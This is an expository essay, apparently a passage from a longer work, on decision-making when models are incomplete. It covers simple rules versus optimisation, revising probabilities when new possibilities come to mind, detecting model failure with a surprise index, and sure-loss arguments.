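For some statistical problems, doubts about a model should not change the decision. In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) imagines a regulator who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States using a trial run only in Pennsylvania. She fears that the drug works differently elsewhere, but does not know whether it works better or worse there. Adusumilli proves that, in the limit of large samples, the best rule is the one she would use if the trial were representative, no matter how strong her fear is. Her possible errors are symmetric around the trial's result, so a less efficient method would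 only add error.

Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, reach a similar result for estimates judged by squared error. They also let a researcher trust some features of a model and doubt the rest, and some kinds of partial trust call for adjusting the standard estimate. But they conclude that economists who ignore part of the information in their data because they distrust their model are usually making a mistake, unless their distrust is extreme.

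These results count against using a cruder method just because the usual model is wrong. But they apply to large samples, and the strongest argument for simple rules is about small samples.

### Why a simple rule can win

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, contrast two manufacturers. One wants to use as little tin as possible for a can that holds 12 ounces of soup. Solid geometry gives the design, and the manufacturer can safely claim that no other uses less tin. The other is designing an aircraft flight control system, whose operating conditions are too complex and uncertain to list completely. An optimal solution to a simplified version of this problem may not be a good solution to the real one.

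Brighton and Gigerenzer call the danger of applying methods made for small worlds to large ones "Savage's problem". They are particularly interested in learning from samples, as when an animal infers where food is likely to be from where it has found food before. Such a learner can do badly by fitting its past observations too closely.

Statisticians explain this by dividing an estimate's average squared error into two parts:

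average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a method's average estimate, over many samples, is from the truth. Variance measures how much the estimates change from one sample to the next. A flexible method usually has low bias but high variance, because it responds to accidental features of each sample.

Suppose a farmer wants to estimate the long-run average yields of two fields, whose true values are 10 and 12 tonnes per hectare. Each field's yearly yield varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. If she averages n years of data for each field separately, her estimates have no bias and a variance of 16/n. If she treats the fields as identical and pools the data, the variance falls to 8/n, but each estimate has a bias of 1 tonne. She could also blend the separate and pooled estimates.

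| Years of data | Average squared error, separate estimates | Average squared error, pooled estimate | Average squared error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.45 |

The pooled model is wrong, since the fields differ, but it gives better estimates until the farmer has eight years of data. A small model that leaves out a real difference can therefore improve a decision, even when including the difference takes no extra computation or attention.

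The blend does better than either method. After four years, the best blend gives one-third of the weight to the field's own average and two-thirds to the pooled average. After 32 years, the field's own average gets four-fifths. To find these weights, the farmer has to know roughly how much fields differ and how much yields vary from year to year. A Bayesian would express that knowledge in a prior. If the farmer's knowledge is poor, the blend may be worse than the simple rule.

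### The equal-split portfolio

The best-known evidence for simple rules comes from investment. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance between average return and variance. To use his method for 50 assets, an investor needs 50 average returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which describe how the returns of each pair of assets move together. The simpler 1/N rule needs none of these 1,325 numbers, because it divides the money equally among the N assets.

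DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 models on seven sets of real data. The models included Markowitz's method and extensions designed to reduce errors in estimation. DeMiguel and colleagues judged every portfolio on returns that the models had not used to make their estimates, and they used three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return above a safe investment by the standard deviation of that excess return
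- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would consider just as good
- turnover, which is the amount of trading the portfolio requires

No model was consistently better than the 1/N rule on any of the measures. Errors in the models' estimates outweighed the gains from optimising. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated, using figures typical of US shares, that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the rule with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. They concluded that investors were still far from being able to obtain the promised gains.

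The study does not show that the 1/N rule is best, because a model that fails to beat the rule consistently can still beat it on some of the data. Gigerenzer popularised the result by saying that an investor with 50 funds would need about 500 years of data, but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, argues that the research behind this story is less clear-cut. The 500-year figure is based on the assumption that investors estimate everything from past returns, but they often know other things about their assets.

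According to an article in Benefits Canada, the 1/N rule ignores essential investment knowledge. The article cites *In Defense of Optimization*, in which Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington blamed the poor results of optimisation models on short samples of recent returns. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat an equal split when they used longer records, or even rough but plausible assumptions about average returns.

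Errors in estimated average returns generally do more damage than errors in estimated covariances, so many researchers have turned to portfolios that minimize variance and ignore average returns. For 50 assets, this approach still requires estimates of 1,275 variances and covariances, but it omits the 50 average returns, which are the least reliable estimates. It therefore simplifies the problem more selectively than ignoring all the data would.

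Others have combined the two approaches, as the farmer did with her fields. In *Markowitz meets Talmud*, Tu and Zhou (2010) mixed the 1/N rule with each of four more sophisticated strategies. The mixtures improved on the sophisticated strategies and beat the 1/N rule in most tests. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* also recommends mixing when there are few assets. With many assets, it finds that an investor can do better than an equal split by adding portfolios based on known patterns in share prices or on machine learning, provided these remain profitable.

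The same paper explains why the 1/N rule is hard to beat. If each asset's return depends on a single factor, such as the overall market, plus its own independent random variation, an equal split averages out that variation as the number of assets grows. The portfolio then approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio, however little data the investor has. The rule works well in such markets because its implicit assumption that the assets are alike is nearly right.

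### What an equal split takes for granted

This explanation supports a Bayesian reply to Brighton and Gigerenzer. In 1967 Paul Samuelson proved that an equal split is the best choice for a risk-averse investor if all the assets' returns are independent and follow the same distribution. So the 1/N rule can be optimal in a particular small world. An investor who uses it has still chosen a model, even if they never write one down.

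The equal-split rule also depends on which options are listed. If a pension plan offers three share funds and one bond fund, an equal split puts 75% of the money into shares. If the plan offers one share fund and three bond funds, it puts in only 25%. The rule does not determine which list is right. Binmore objected to deriving priors from ignorance for the same reason.

In DeMiguel and colleagues' data, for example, the options were mostly ready-made portfolios, such as groups of companies in the same industry, and not individual shares. Each option was already diversified, so splitting money equally among them risked less than it might have among single companies. The people who built the portfolios had made many of the important decisions before anyone applied the rule.

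Brighton and Gigerenzer could accept all this and still defend the rule. An investor can find out that equal splits have worked well without knowing why, and can test them on new data without a correct model of the market. Supporters of this approach call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it. But to use the rule in a new market, an investor has to judge whether that market resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, which again requires some model of both.

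Gorazda (2021), in *Can we remain rational in the large world?*, argues that ecological rationality probably predicts behaviour poorly and gives people little help in making decisions. He suggests that the only reasonable method outside small worlds is repeated trial and error, which may eventually turn a large world into a small one. This is good advice for someone who can recover from the errors. An investor can try a new rule with a little money, but the manufacturer of the flight control system cannot learn about every rare condition by letting aircraft crash, and has to rely on simulations that are themselves small worlds.

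## Revising the model after a surprise

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes get a result that its model leaves out. Suppose the omelette-maker cracks the sixth egg and finds it hard-boiled. His table has one column for a good egg and one for a rotten egg, but none for a hard-boiled one. Binmore would say that the man was never in a small world, because he had not examined every eventuality in advance. Binmore may be right, but the man still has to decide what to believe and do next.

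### Why conditionalisation cannot add a state

Conditionalisation only rescales old probabilities, dividing them by the old probability of the evidence. If a hypothesis H had a probability of zero, its new probability is also zero, whatever the evidence. If the evidence had a probability of zero, the rule requires dividing by zero. And if the agent had never considered H, there is no old probability to rescale.

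Aronowitz (2025), in *The Problem of New Theories*, describes someone who thinks there is an even chance that their roommate went shopping. After seeing pears in the fridge, the person raises the probability to about 0.8. Then they notice that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to them that their friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. Conditionalisation removes possibilities and shares out their probability among the rest, so it cannot add the possibility that Nina visited. Richard Jeffrey's extension of the rule to uncertain evidence doesn't help, because it too only moves probability among possibilities the person already has.

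Aronowitz separates two problems. The accommodation problem is how to adjust the other probabilities once Nina has come to mind. The learning problem is whether thinking of Nina was a rational response to the leaves. Most of the literature is about accommodation, but Aronowitz suspects the answers are connected, since a theory someone worked out from the evidence may deserve different treatment from one that came to them on a whim.

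### Ruling nothing out

An agent could try to avoid the problem by giving every coherent hypothesis a probability above zero from the start, a requirement philosophers call regularity. David Lewis defended it by pointing out that someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability, and learns by conditionalisation, will keep rejecting it however strong the evidence for it becomes. Others appeal to human fallibility. Even someone who has never made a mistake balancing a chequebook shouldn't be certain they haven't made one this time.

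Most objections to regularity involve infinity. In a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, for example, giving every number the same positive probability makes the total exceed 1. Greco argues that regularity fails for limited agents even without such cases. The states in a model must have a total probability of 1, so any possibility left out of the model gets zero, as if it had been ruled out.

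Adding more states does not solve this, because the entries in the table also rule out possibilities. A poker player's table may show that calling a bet with the better hand wins the pot, but the opponent might be so angry at losing that he shoots the player. To allow for every such result, the player would have to describe acts and states in enough detail to determine exactly what happens, which would turn the model into a grand world. Greco concludes that regularity is a poor model of human humility, since a person who tried to follow it would be ignoring their own limits.

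A zero probability in the table need not be the person's real opinion, as a defender of regularity could reply. The omelette-maker left out hard-boiled eggs, but he wouldn't have bet his house that there were none in the carton. This supports Greco's view more than regularity, because the man can act on doubts outside his model only by changing it.

### None of the above

A simpler way to leave room for surprises is to add one catch-all state, "none of the above", and give it a small probability. Suppose the omelette-maker gives it 1% and reduces the probabilities of the other two states in proportion.

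| Act | Good (0.891) | Rotten (0.099) | None of the above (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | ? |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | ? |

Greco uses a table like this to show that nobody can say how well an act would turn out in a state nobody has described. The missing payoffs don't always matter. The first two columns contribute 8.910 to the bowl and 8.712 to the saucer, so the saucer is better only if it beats the bowl by more than 19.8 in the unknown state. No two results in the original table differ by more than 10. If the catch-all had a probability of 5%, a difference of more than 3.8 would be enough, and the agent would need to know something about the missing payoffs.

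Likelihoods under the catch-all are harder to supply. Physicists can work out how probable an observation is if Newton's mechanics is true, but not how probable it is if the truth is some theory nobody has thought of. Suppose the omelette-maker sees something with a probability of 0.001 under the states he has listed. If the observation is equally improbable under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability stays at 1%. If the observation has a probability of 0.1 under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability rises to about 50%. He has no basis for choosing between 0.001 and 0.1.

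Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, raise the more basic doubt that a person can understand "none of the above" without some idea of the full set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones above. This doubt is not decisive, since they accept that people hold beliefs about vaguely specified things all the time. But they see no good argument that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox approach, describing awareness growth as an increased ability to tell possibilities apart. On this view, the omelette-maker had always left room for a hard-boiled egg and has only learned to distinguish it from other oddities.

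Greco relies on a person's readiness to rebuild the model when they meet evidence they hadn't planned for, rather than on a catch-all hypothesis. He admits this is a vague account of open-mindedness. He considers a sharper version, on which a rational person can give a hypothesis zero probability only if some circumstance would make them reconsider it. He doesn't commit to it, because the best way for a limited mind to choose its models might permanently exclude some hypotheses.

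An agent can use a catch-all and still be willing to rebuild its model. The catch-all can make the agent more careful before a surprise, but it does not help determine the probabilities in the new model.

### Keeping the old odds

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule for that step. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the possibilities they already knew should keep their relative odds. If P is the person's old probability and P⁺ the new one, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

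P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the omelette-maker remembers, before he cracks the egg, that his wife sometimes boils eggs and puts them back in the carton. He gives this new state a probability of 0.2. The old states share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before:

| | Good | Rotten | Hard-boiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.1 | not considered |
| After | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.2 |

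A good egg is still nine times as likely as a rotten one. The rule reverses conditionalisation. If he then learns that the egg is raw, he divides 0.72 and 0.08 by 0.8 and gets back to 0.9 and 0.1. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 probability that the egg isn't raw, which he has to get from somewhere else.

The new state has a probability of 0.2, so the bowl's earlier advantage of 0.2 over the saucer now counts for 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. He should therefore switch only if the saucer beats the bowl by more than 0.8 when the egg is hard-boiled. It doesn't, since a boiled egg does no harm to the other five and the saucer still needs washing. His two-state table was adequate for this choice even though it left out the hard-boiled egg.

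The argument for the rule is that people should not change opinions without a reason. Remembering that some eggs are boiled is no evidence about whether a raw egg is fresh. Steele and Stefánsson report that Karni and Vierø express this idea in terms of preferences. A person's preferences conditional on the old states should stay the same when new states appear.

The possibility of a hard-boiled egg adds a state that excludes both of the old ones. The omelette-maker might also split an old state, on realising that a good egg may have one yolk or two. Philosophers call the first change expansion and the second refinement. The philosopher Richard Bradley holds that the old states should keep their relative probabilities in both cases. Splitting a state should leave its total probability unchanged, so the 0.9 for a good egg is divided between one yolk and two. Adding a state should shrink all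 the old probabilities by the same proportion.

### New possibilities that change the odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that neither half of this principle holds in general. In one example, a person sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person becomes convinced that the two are having an affair, not just friends. Somebody then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This adds a possibility and also makes an affair less likely relative to friendship.

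In another of their examples, a person splits existing states into finer ones. The person is going to a cinema that will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and realises that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner is a simple-minded man who would probably choose a film with easy language, and thrillers tend to have easier language. Suppose the person first gave a thriller a probability of 0.5, and now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, whereas under Bradley's principle it would stay at 0.5.

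Steele and Stefánsson consider several replies:

- The cinema-goer was just reasoning badly before, since they already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the person could not have drawn the conclusion without the idea of language difficulty, which supplied the missing link.
- "They are having an affair" means something different once the party has come to mind, so no old opinion has changed. This saves the rule by making it almost empty, because any change of awareness could then count as a change of meaning.
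- The person first makes room for the new possibility at the old odds, and then learns something in the ordinary way that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the extra step unmotivated, because nothing happens that the person could be learning from.

The last reply is more useful than they allow. A limited agent can sensibly start from the old odds and then ask whether the new possibility bears on them. But this turns Karni and Vierø's rule into a starting point. Some formal work takes a similar approach. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) combines awareness growth with ordinary conditioning, and treats reverse Bayesianism as the case in which conditioning has no effect. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) points out that telling someone about something may convey information as well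 as expand their awareness. For example, if the man's wife mentions boiled eggs just as he reaches for the carton, he can ask why she brought them up.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, offers a pair of cases that no adjustment of this kind can handle by looking at the old numbers alone. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the sensible results are these:

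| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the flat example, the landlord and Bob keep their relative odds. If heads and the lion did the same, the probability of heads would fall to 0.4, which is absurd for a fair coin. Yet the two cases started with the same structure and numbers.

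The coin also seems to count against a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It requires only that probabilities conditional on the old possibilities stay the same. Given that the coin shows either heads or a lion, the probability of heads has risen from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule in cases of splitting but leave open whether it always holds when someone adds a state.

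Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to a shared house would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend of the household would be astonished. Mahtani suggests that the attitudes that explain this difference also determine how the probabilities should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the cases combine two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

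For a bounded agent, the most helpful difference between the cases is why it chose the original numbers. The 0.5 for heads came from the shape of the coin, which a new engraving doesn't affect. The 0.5 for Bob came from there being only two people who might be singing, and that has changed. An agent can work out whether to keep a number only if it remembers why it chose it.

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, doubts that there is any strict rule. Pettigrew applies six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth and finds that they support three different norms. One allows any new probabilities, another imposes modest limits, and the third is implausibly strict.

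Pettigrew also gives a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each. They then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and give each of the four positions 1/4, so "liberal" rises to 1/2. The example relies on dividing probability equally over whatever list one has, the habit that Binmore criticised. But Pettigrew needs to claim only that the change is permissible, and the person seems to have had no reason for the original thirds except the length of the list.

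### Leaving room for unseen kinds

An agent that has met many surprises can use its record to estimate how likely the next one is. Huttegger (2017), in *Large Worlds*, studies learning rules for agents that do not know in advance what kinds of things they will encounter. Many standard models of learning assume that the agent already knows the possible states, acts and outcomes. Huttegger contrasts them with Richard Price's example of a person just brought into the world, who watches the sun go down for the first time and has no idea whether it will return.

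The simplest rule that leaves room for unseen kinds goes back to the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. Suppose an agent has made n observations, and n_i of them were of kind i. Then

P(next is of kind i) = n_i / (n + θ)

P(next is of a new kind) = θ / (n + θ)

The larger the positive number θ, the more probability the agent gives to a new cause. Suppose the omelette-maker has had 18 ruined breakfasts, 12 because of rotten eggs and 6 because he burnt the omelette. If θ = 2, the probability that the next ruined breakfast is due to a rotten egg is 12/20 = 0.6, the probability that it is due to burning is 6/20 = 0.3, and the probability that it has a cause he hasn't seen before is 2/20 = 0.1.

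Then the cat knocks over the bowl. He now has 19 observations, and the probabilities become 12/21 for a rotten egg, 6/21 for burning, 1/21 for the cat and 2/21 for something new. Rotten eggs are still twice as likely as burning, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies this connection in a general setting, where sampling a novel object leaves the relative likelihoods of the earlier ones unchanged.

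The rule handles the catch-all better than a guess of 1% does, because the reserve shrinks as experience accumulates. After 198 ruined breakfasts it would be 2/200, or 1%. It shrinks slowly enough that, if the rule is right, new causes will keep turning up indefinitely. Grant and Quiggin similarly proposed in 2013 that an agent should base the probability of a catch-all on its past experience of overlooking things.

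The agent still has to choose θ, and the rule uses only the counts, so it ignores everything else, including the order of the observations. Its predictions would not reflect that all the burnt omelettes came after the man bought a new stove. The rule also gives no payoffs for the unseen kinds. It applies only if the agent recognises a new kind when it meets one, which is easy with a cat in the bowl but harder when something new looks like something familiar.

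### Noticing that the model is failing

A medical diagnosis program whose model omits a disease may confidently misdiagnose a patient who has it. In *Conflict and Surprise*, Laskey (2013; first published 1991) uses this example to ask how a system could notice that a case falls outside its model.

A surprise is a reason to doubt the model if some other model would have made the evidence much more probable. A low probability under the current model is not enough, because when there are many pieces of evidence, every combination is improbable. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, yet one of those sequences has to happen. The agent could settle the question by building a full alternative model and comparing the two, but it adopted a small model to avoid that work.

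Laskey's solution is a "straw model", a simple rival that nobody believes but that is likely to fit better than the real model when something has gone wrong. If P is the model's probability for the evidence e and P_s is the straw model's, the index of surprise is

c = log₂( P_s(e) / P(e) )

Each additional unit means the straw model fits twice as well relative to the real model. Laskey proves that if the real model is right, the probability that the index c exceeds K is less than 2^(−K). Any evidence with an index above K is more than 2^K times as probable under the straw model as under the real one. The straw model's probabilities for all such evidence add up to at most 1, so the real model's must add up to less than 2^(−K). An index above 7 should therefore occur less than once in 128 cases.

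Finn Jensen and colleagues proposed a straw model that treats the pieces of evidence as unrelated. In a good model they should be related, because they all depend on what the agent wants to know. Suppose the omelette-maker can smell the egg and put it in water. A rotten egg has a 99% chance of smelling bad and a 99% chance of floating, while a good egg has a 1% chance of each. As before, 90% of eggs are good.

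| Result | Probability in his model | Probability if the tests were unrelated | Index of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smell, sinks | 0.882 | 0.796 | −0.1 |
| Smells, floats | 0.098 | 0.012 | −3.1 |
| Smells, sinks | 0.010 | 0.096 | 3.3 |
| No smell, floats | 0.010 | 0.096 | 3.3 |

Suppose the egg smells bad but sinks. The two tests cancel out, so conditionalisation gives a probability of 0.9 that the egg is good, the same as if he had not tested it. That probability gives him no reason to suspect a problem, but the index of 3.3 does, and it might lead him to discover that the smell is coming from the drain.

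Even a correct model can produce a high index. Laskey's theorem limits the probability of an index this high to about 10% in a correct model, and in this model the probability is 2%. Small positive values are even weaker evidence of a problem. Laskey constructs a model in which Jensen's index is positive 55% of the time even when the model is correct. If the model already contains an unlikely explanation for the evidence, Laskey suggests looking for further evidence that this explanation would predict. If the agent finds it, the index will usually fall, and the agent can keep the model.

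Laskey also proposes attaching "rebuttals" to the parts of a model, stating conditions under which those parts would not apply. For example, the smell test would not apply if something else in the kitchen smelled. When the index is high, the agent can check the rebuttals to see what may have gone wrong. Rebuttals also record the reasons behind the agent's numbers, which would have helped in Mahtani's cases. Monitoring them all would take a lot of computation, because including one for every variable would double the number of variables, so Laskey looks for less demanding ways to detect that one has become probable.

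The agent has to decide how high the index must be before it starts looking for a new model. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013; first published 1990), an earlier paper by Laskey, notes that a previous proposal had not settled this. The threshold should depend on how often the model fails and how much effort a search takes. Suppose the man thinks there is a 1% chance that his model doesn't apply, and that the straw model predicts roughly what he would see in that case. An index of 3.3 then raises the chance of failure to about 9%, and an index of 7 raises it to 56%. If checking the drain takes ten seconds, a 9% chance is more than enough reason to check it.

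An agent can pass every test of this kind and still be using the wrong model, because the warnings depend on choosing a straw model that resembles the actual failure. A hard-boiled egg doesn't smell and it sinks, so its index is −0.1, the same as a fresh egg's. The program that misdiagnoses a patient would also show no conflict if the unknown disease had the same symptoms as a known one.

### Sure loss over time

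An agent that changes its model will sometimes change its mind about what to do. Loui (2013; first published 1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, treats this as normal. Each analysis of a decision is an argument for an act, and an analysis that takes more into account can defeat one that takes less into account. In Loui's example, a traveller may rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car. The Alfa is worth 10 if the traveller's department pays, which has a 40% chance, and −1 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, compared with 2 for the economy car. The traveller then remembers that the head of department will be annoyed, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected utility falls to 0.8, so the economy car is now better.

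Savage's ideal person would never be surprised in this way, because the numbers in their analysis already reflect everything they leave out of it. Loui thinks that real deliberators should expect such surprises, and that the remedy for small worlds is to enlarge them over time. When time runs out, the traveller acts on the best argument available.

The objection is that such an agent can end up with a sure loss, known as a Dutch book. It might commit to one act, think further, and then prefer a second act that guarantees a loss when combined with the first. Loui replies, crediting the philosopher Henry Kyburg, that these Dutch books are only hypothetical, because nobody would take the second act after committing to the first.

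The omelette-maker's awareness growth provides a test. Before he thinks of boiled eggs, he will pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the egg is good, and 10 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is rotten. A bookmaker sells him both tickets for a dollar, then mentions that the egg might be boiled. He now values the tickets at 72 and 8 cents. If he sells them back for 80 cents, he loses 20 cents whatever state the egg is in.

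In ordinary learning, the average of the probabilities a person might have after a test equals the probability they have before it, so a bookmaker who knows no more than they do cannot predict which way their betting prices will move. But when someone adds a state to a model with no catch-all, the total probability of the old states can only fall. Anybody who knows that the person is about to hear of a new possibility can profit by selling them bets on the old states and buying the bets back afterwards at a lower price.

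Loui's reply is partly right. The man can refuse to sell the tickets, and then he will lose his dollar only if the egg is hard-boiled. But he has already paid a dollar for tickets that he now thinks are worth 80 cents. If someone offers him 85 cents, he should accept, even though this guarantees a loss of 15 cents. Keeping the tickets to avoid a certain loss would cost him another 5 cents on average. So Loui is wrong that nobody would ever take the second act, since it can be the best option left.

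This does not show that the man was irrational to change his model. The farmer with two forecasts for Saturday could have avoided her loss by comparing them, but the man had not thought of boiled eggs when he bought the tickets. His mistake, if he made one, was to stake so much on a model he had reason to think was incomplete. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post, describes the same danger on a larger scale, where advanced AI systems could make catastrophic commitments because their models are missing important hypotheses. An agent that commits early has had less time to think, so it is more likely to later discover a consideration that would have changed its plan.

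An agent can protect itself when it makes the bet by including a clause that refunds its stake if something unforeseen happens. Suppose the ticket on a good egg is void if the egg turns out to be neither good nor rotten, and the man gets his 90 cents back. After he thinks of boiled eggs, the ticket is worth 0.72 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.90 = $0.90, which is what he paid. Reverse Bayesianism guarantees this because the price of such a bet depends only on the relative odds of the old states. The clause doesn't protect him when those odds should change, as with heads and the lion. Grant and Quiggin's conditions for sequential consistency describe other cases in which greater awareness gives a person no reason to regret an earlier choice.

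Many acts cannot include a refund, but some are easier to reverse than others. If something unforeseen is wrong with the egg, breaking it into the bowl may ruin the other five, while breaking it into the saucer leaves the man free to decide what to do. Suppose such a surprise would make the bowl worth 0 and the saucer 7, as a rotten egg does, and that the bowl is better by 0.2 otherwise. If the probability of a surprise is x, the saucer is better when 7x is greater than 0.2 × (1 − x), or x is above about 2.8%. He can choose without knowing what the surprise would be, as long as he has a rough idea of how often his model has failed and which of his options he could still reverse.
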